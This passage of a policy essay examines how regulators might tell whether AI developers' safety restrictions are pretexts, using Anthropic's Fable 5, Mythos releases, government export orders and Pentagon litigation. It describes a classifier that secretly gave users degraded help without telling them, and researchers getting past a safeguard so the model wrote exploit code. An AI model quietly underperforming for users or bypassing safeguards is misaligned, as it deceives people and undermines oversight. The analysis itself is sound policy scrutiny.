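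This is a reasonable technical argument, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after its apology. But the company had faced the same problem with its other safeguards and solved it differently. For cybersecurity, where the danger was much better established, it built a visible safeguard and had outsiders attack it for more than 1,000 hours. For biology, it was not ready to restrict questions narrowly, so it openly sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model.

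Anthropic could have launched later or accepted a visible limit on AI research that was too broad. A delay would have reduced sales, and a broad limit would have irritated many programmers. Hiding the limit avoided both problems, which suggests that Anthropic cared at least as much about the launch schedule as about the danger, although it also saw an early launch as good for users.

This convenience harmed the people whom the classifier flagged by mistake. Suppose a university team is testing a training method that might make models more honest. The team's code resembles frontier development, so Fable gives it mediocre help without saying so. The experiment fails, and the team drops a good idea. With a warning, the team could have switched to another model or complained, and Anthropic would have learned about its mistake. Hiding the limit also made it almost impossible for outsiders to check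 Anthropic's promise of "very few" false alarms.

The launch announcement made matters worse by saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model, and that in those sessions Fable performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. Those sessions would have included any that Anthropic had secretly weakened. The claim was nearly true for customers as a whole but false for those affected, who could have found out only by reading the system card and guessing that it applied to them. A consumer protection agency could reasonably ask whether the claim was deceptive, whatever Anthropic's motive for the restriction.

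Still, Anthropic published the policy on launch day, including its methods, target and reason, even though it hid the individual cases where it applied the policy. A company that wanted only to hinder its competitors in secret had no need to disclose the policy, although it may have feared that an employee would otherwise reveal it.

The quick reversal shows that Anthropic could offer a visible version and would accept its drawbacks once the public objected. Anthropic already had the necessary technology, since the visible version works like the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The reversal doesn't establish that the visible version protects equally well, and critics might still fail if a court required them to prove that, as the court in *Epic* did. But if Anthropic bore the burden of proof, as the American Medical Association did, its own words about the "wrong tradeoff" would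 make the hidden version very hard to defend.

We can learn much less from the reversal about the restriction itself, because Anthropic kept it. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would have been far better to drop this category of refusals.

### Two readings and the records that would decide between them

On the reading most favourable to Anthropic, its staff saw the model speeding up their own work and realised it would do the same for less careful companies. They acted before the model crossed a threshold, because by then competitors would already have benefited. They couldn't rule out a larger danger, and neither could METR. They aimed the limits at a tiny share of traffic and published what they were doing. Their mistake was to hide the effect from users, and they corrected it almost at once.

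On the commercial reading, Anthropic needed a better way to enforce the rule against helping competitors already in its terms of service, and it used its risk assessment to explain the restriction. That assessment had rated the risk "very low" and found no threshold crossed. The restriction matched Anthropic's commercial interest, since it applied to work on competing models regardless of the competitor's safeguards and did not apply to Anthropic's own research. Anthropic also left the policy out of an announcement that customers would read. One section heading in the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", though that may only mean safeguards against use by competitors.

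Both readings fit the public evidence. The company's internal records could separate them.

| Record | What would favour the safety reading | What would favour the commercial reading |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Safety staff raised it after measuring how much the model sped up research | Business staff raised it to slow particular competitors |
| Instructions for the classifier | They define the target by how powerful the new model would be | They cover weak models that merely compete with Claude |
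| Papers on the options | Staff considered access for careful developers and found a safety problem with it | Nobody considered it |
| Requests for exemptions | The answer depended on the customer's safeguards | The answer depended on the customer's spending |
| Messages about hiding the limit | Staff worried about people probing it | Staff worried about complaints and lost sales |

Some of these records exist. While developing the safeguards, Anthropic gave its Claude models internal documents about them and interviewed the models for their reactions. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and the company reports that it had resolved the central ones by launch. A regulator could ask for the internal documents, which predate the public outcry, and for the concerns Mythos 5 raised.

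Even candid messages may be hard to interpret. An employee who shares Anthropic's belief that a careful company does more good at the frontier could write "we need to protect our lead" and mean it as a safety argument. Decisions on exemptions would be better evidence. If Anthropic refused a competitor with strong safeguards but made an exception for a large customer with weak ones, that belief would not explain the difference.

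### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had stronger outside support for an earlier restriction. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. It considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for a general release.

Some people doubted this, since a company can also make a product attractive by calling it dangerous. Ball took the claim seriously in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He pointed out that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft had joined the project and seemed to believe in the danger. The chair of the Federal Reserve and the treasury secretary had also called an urgent meeting of bank leaders. Ball added that the model's abilities were roughly what you would expect from its size and computing power.

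This evidence is useful but not fully independent. The partners got early access to a valuable tool, so they had a reason to endorse the project, and the officials may have relied on what Anthropic told them. Ball himself wanted private organisations to inspect developers and verify such claims.

The UK government's AI Security Institute later provided better evidence, in test results it shared with Anthropic for the system card. In those tests, Mythos Preview was the only model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute judged that the model could attack small, poorly secured company networks once it had a way in. The simulations had no active defenders, so they don't show that the model could defeat a well-run security team.

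Anthropic's own tests supported the same conclusion. When given known crashes in the Firefox browser's code, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 70.8% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The limits on AI research had no comparable support. In the training test, the gap between Mythos 5 and models already on the market was much smaller.

A regulator could therefore accept that Anthropic had a good reason to restrict Mythos Preview. But the institute tested what the model could do, so Anthropic can't use the results to decide whether to admit a large bank before a regional one, or a software giant before the volunteers who maintain a program that thousands of hospitals use. To choose fairly between them, Anthropic would need to know how many people depend on each organisation's software, whether the organisation can fix the flaws that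 the model finds, and how well it would protect its access to the model.

The choice of partners also becomes more valuable as the danger grows. If a model can find flaws that no other tool can, the case for giving it to very few companies is strong, and each of those companies gains a larger advantage over the ones left out. A regulator with good evidence of risk should therefore look more closely at how the developer picks its partners.

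In June, Anthropic planned to let cybersecurity organisations apply for Mythos 5 "in a more systematic manner" and to expand access in consultation with the US government. Government involvement makes it harder for the company to choose partners purely for its own benefit. But officials who know about cyberattacks may not notice that a rejected applicant sells a competing security product, unless the developer publishes its criteria and the applicant has someone to complain to.

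## Reaching a decision and limiting the regulator's own discretion

Outside evidence supported Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, but it couldn't justify the company's choice of partners. A regulator who could only accept or reject Anthropic's judgment as a whole would get one of those points wrong, so it helps to have more than two options.

| Decision | Evidence that justifies it | What would change it |
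|---|---|---|
| Rely on the framework | Outsiders have confirmed the main tests, the developer has kept its earlier promises, and the measure costs nobody else access or business | A broken promise, an unannounced change, or a model that the tests didn't cover |
| Rely on parts of it | Good evidence supports some of the developer's claims, such as how dangerous a model is, but not others | Evidence on the remaining claims, or an error in a claim that the regulator had accepted |
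| Require reasons or records | The developer gains from a measure it hasn't fully explained, or cites an exception that isn't in the text | Dated records that match the explanation, or a refusal to provide them |
| Commission an outside review | The records conflict, or the regulator lacks the skill to judge them | The reviewer's findings |
| Give it no weight | The developer misled the regulator, withheld essential records, or gave a reason that played no real part in its decision | Successful tests by outsiders, and a period in which the developer keeps its promises |

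For Mythos Preview, a regulator could rely on Anthropic's account of the danger and ask separately how the company chose its partners. It would need records to assess Fable 5's limits on AI research, because the public evidence fits both a sincere and a commercial motive. OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause might need an outside reviewer to judge whether the company had good enough evidence about autonomy.

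A regulator that gives a framework no weight decides the question from other evidence. It may still agree with the developer, because a hacking tool may be dangerous even if the company lied about its reasons for restricting it. Giving the framework no weight isn't a penalty. To impose one, the regulator would need to prove that the company broke a law.

The regulator also has to decide what happens to the measure during the inquiry. A restriction on access should usually stay in place, because nobody can undo the release of a dangerous capability. If a small company might not survive the wait, the regulator could ask the developer to offer that company supervised access. When a developer uses its framework to justify a release, the cautious choice is to delay the release. The regulator needs legal power to do that, and California's SB 53 doesn't provide it.

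### When an inquiry is worth its cost

An inquiry takes time on both sides, so the regulator needs some idea of how much suspicion justifies one. The invented developer that denied six security companies access to its next model can illustrate this, with numbers that are also invented.

Suppose the regulator thinks one in five restrictions like this is a pretext. It then notices that the developer announced the rule a month after losing a large contract to one of the six companies, and guesses that such timing is three times as likely if the safety reason is a pretext. A trade newspaper also reports that the sales department wanted the six companies gone, and the regulator considers such a report twice as likely if the reason is a pretext.

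The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, and each new sign multiplies the first number.

| Evidence so far | Odds of pretext | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The timing | 3 to 4 | About 43% |
| The timing and a newspaper report with its own source | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| The timing and a newspaper report that only infers a motive from it | 3 to 4 | About 43% |

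The article is new evidence if the reporter spoke to someone in the sales department. But if the reporter only noticed the lost contract and drew the obvious conclusion, a regulator who raised the probability to 60% because of the article would be counting the same fact twice.

Suppose an inquiry costs 1 unit, an undetected pretext costs 10 units in lost business and higher prices, and an inquiry has a 50% chance of exposing a pretext. On average the inquiry saves 10 × 0.5 × the probability of pretext, so it is worthwhile when that probability is above 20%. At 43% it saves about 2.1 units and at 60% it saves 3, so the regulator should go ahead regardless of where the newspaper got its story. With no warning sign, the inquiry would only break even.

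These inputs are all judgments. Nobody has counted how many AI restrictions turned out to be pretexts, so the 20% is a guess. The "three times" depends on how often sincere developers announce safety rules just after losing a contract, which nobody has counted either. The costs combine lost sales, higher prices and officials' time in one unit, and people who care more about competition will choose a higher figure for an undetected pretext.

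If the developer's staff write careful memos and an inquiry has only a 20% chance of exposing a pretext, the threshold rises to 50%, and the decision depends on the newspaper's source. The calculation leaves out the risk that an inquiry will condemn a sincere safeguard. If that risk were 10% for a genuine measure, and the resulting harm were 20 units, the threshold would rise from 20% to about 43%.

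The regulator should also count evidence in the developer's favour. Suppose the developer's own security service follows the same rule, and the regulator thinks this is only a third as likely if the rule is a pretext as if it isn't. The odds of pretext fall from 6:4 (60%) to 2:4 (33%). The calculation is mainly useful for showing which disagreements matter. Even a 60% probability justifies only asking questions, and the regulator shouldn't publish the figure as if it were a finding.

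### What to ask for, and how to protect it

The request should be narrow enough for the developer to answer in weeks. In the case of the six companies, it would cover:

- every draft of the access rule, with its date and author;
- risk assessments dated before the decision, including any that argued against the rule;
- revenue forecasts that mention the rule or the six companies;
- the papers and minutes of the board or committee that approved it, with the options it rejected;
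- requests for exemptions, and the answers.

The regulator should start with the earliest draft and the earliest risk assessment, because they may end the inquiry. If they show that the safety team proposed the rule after a real attack and before the lost contract, the regulator might not need anything else.

A revenue forecast that the finance department made after the announcement is very weak evidence of pretext, because companies routinely make such forecasts. The paper on which executives based their decision is stronger evidence if it discussed the customers they would win at much greater length than the attacks they would prevent.

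Some of these records are trade secrets, and a leak could hurt the developer more than an adverse decision would. US federal law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and it lets agencies withhold confidential business information from public records requests. A regulator can also use supervised reading rooms, access logs, and experts who agree not to work for a competitor for a fixed period.

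The regulator will sometimes have to test the developer's claims with its competitors. It can do this without showing them any documents, for instance by asking the six companies whether they would accept supervised access and what it would cost them. If the developer says everything is secret, the regulator can start with a list of the documents' dates, authors and subjects. The dates alone may show whether anyone assessed the danger before the sales department proposed the rule.

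### The order that suspended Fable 5

Officials can also hide their motives. A government that wanted to punish a critic or help a friend could use the power to question a company's reasons and demand its messages.

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a letter to Anthropic alone, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that applied even to the company's foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that the order was so broad that it had to switch both models off for everyone.

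The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. According to TechCentral, Amazon researchers asked the model to read code and fix its flaws, and Fable identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable competing models could do the same. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the Commerce Department ended the order on June 30.

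The public evidence doesn't show that the order was a pretext. The researchers had got past a safeguard, and officials may have known more than they said. But the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. It also had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it. Outsiders therefore can't compare the government's explanation with its records, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York*. The R Street Institute, a policy research group, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that "becomes inconvenient".

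Anthropic's point about other models suggests a way to test the government's reasons. If officials tried the same request on competitors' models and it worked, they should have treated those companies the same way or explained why not.

### The secret review under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the export-control order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models before release. Under the executive order, nothing in the relevant section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Lutnick's letter then required a licence under separate export-control powers, so the limit in Trump's order didn't protect Anthropic.

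The government gets up to 30 days to examine a model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that an earlier draft of the executive order reportedly asked for up to 90 days, but Trump worried about American companies' competition with China. A classified test of cyber abilities determines which models the process covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision, not a civilian regulator.

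In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that such reviews are reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects to how much else is secret. By August, the White House had said it would not publish the framework for the reviews. About 100 organisations had early access to models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. OpenAI's two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6 had left it unclear when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out.

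This secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* suggests that developers who take part may face less scrutiny from regulators or win government contracts faster. A company on good terms with the White House could get a quick review and those benefits, while a company that had criticised it waited the full 30 days. Outsiders could not tell whether the critic's model was more dangerous. The choice of partners raises the same problem as in Anthropic's own programme, but here officials help choose them.

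### The supply-chain designation

The strongest evidence of government pretext comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department formalized the designation within days under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

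Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the mismatches that persuaded her:

- Three days before his announcement, Hegseth had threatened either to designate Anthropic a risk or to use a law that would treat it as essential to national security.
- An official wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth ordered it.
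- The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government switched to the danger that a future version might be "poisoned".
- The memo's author was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed the company, "I think we are very close here."
- The statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contains no discussion of any.

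Lin found that the department's reasons appeared pretextual, and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

Her ruling on free speech also contains a useful test for mixed motives. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it *would* have taken them anyway, not just that it *could* have. A regulator could similarly ask the invented developer whether it would have excluded the six security companies if they had not been taking its customers, and check the answer against how the developer treats companies that don't compete with it.

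On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

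Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor enforcing its limits openly and honestly does not pose this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But it rejected the retaliation claim, which she had accepted on much the same facts, so whether the government acted on a pretext remains in dispute. The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin would not assume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the Washington majority excused the missing steps because they "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If courts accept that reasoning, procedural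 rules will protect people least from officials who have already made up their minds.

Neither dispute is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. Meanwhile, the department can exclude Claude from its own work and from the work its contractors do for it.

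### Rules for the regulator

These disputes suggest several rules that a regulator should adopt before it investigates anyone.

The regulator should publish its criteria for reviewing safety measures. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long stated which strengths of encryption they cover, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. A regulator could likewise announce what will trigger a review, such as a restriction that excludes the developer's competitors. Companies may design their measures to avoid a published trigger, so the regulator also needs some power to open other cases, provided it explains why.

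The regulator should treat companies alike. Before acting against one developer, officials should check whether others have the same flaw or the same kind of rule, and record what they found. They should also give conflicting jobs to different people. The official who assessed Anthropic's risk to the Defense Department was negotiating with the company at the time, and the department's regulations assigned the assessment to someone else.

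Every review needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. De Mooy proposes that the developer should then be free to release its model, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. This prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but it is risky if they are late because the tests were difficult. The choice is easier for a pretext inquiry. When time runs out, the developer's restriction stays in force and the regulator closes the case, unless it can give written reasons for continuing.

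The regulator should give written reasons with its decision and respond to the developer's arguments. Ideally, it should show the developer the main evidence beforehand. In August 2026, in a case Lin cites about a Chinese company, the Washington appeals court required the government to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before labelling a company a security risk, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. The Commerce Department might well have claimed urgency in June. An emergency order could take effect at once but lapse after, say, ten days unless officials justify it in writing. Under that rule, Anthropic could have shown officials that other models had the same flaw, if that was true.

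A company should also be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. If the decision would cause permanent harm, the company should be able to appeal before it takes effect. De Mooy would let developers appeal to another government authority. She also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. With those figures, the public could see whether the government's critics wait longer than its supporters.

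The most important limits on a regulator's discretion should be in legislation, because an agency can abandon rules it made for itself, and officials who dislike one procedure can look for a statute that doesn't require it. Anthropic has asked for something similar. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

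### Whether pretext review would discourage precise promises

Developers could object that this gives them another reason to be vague, on top of SB 53's penalties for breaking precise promises. If a detailed access rule can lead to demands for board papers, a developer may publish only something like "we may limit access where appropriate".

The objection is serious, but a regulator can partly answer it through its choice of cases. It should decide whether to review a measure based on how the measure affects other people, not on how much the developer wrote about it. A company that excludes competitors under a vague clause should face more questions than one that excludes them under a detailed rule published before the dispute, because the second company has already answered some of them. The invented developer could have avoided much of the inquiry by publishing criteria that an independent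 expert had checked and applying them to itself.

The regulator also should not treat every mention of a competitor in a memo as evidence of bad faith. If it does, staff will stop writing such candid memos, and investigators will later find only polished ones. The regulator could promise not to count a commercial remark against a developer when safety staff had independently supported the measure.

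These answers work best for developers that want the regulator's trust. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't need approval to release a model, so it may decide that deference isn't worth the trouble of writing a precise framework. Minimum requirements for a framework's contents, like those in the federal FRONTIER Act bill, would address this problem more reliably than any reward.

No study has measured how much pretext review would deter developers, but the supply-chain dispute offers some evidence about punishment. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Both groups supported Anthropic's side, but the fear is reasonable. Anthropic had told the department exactly what it would not allow, and the Washington court treated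 its openly stated restrictions as grounds for excluding it. A developer that read the decision might conclude it is safer not to state its limits.
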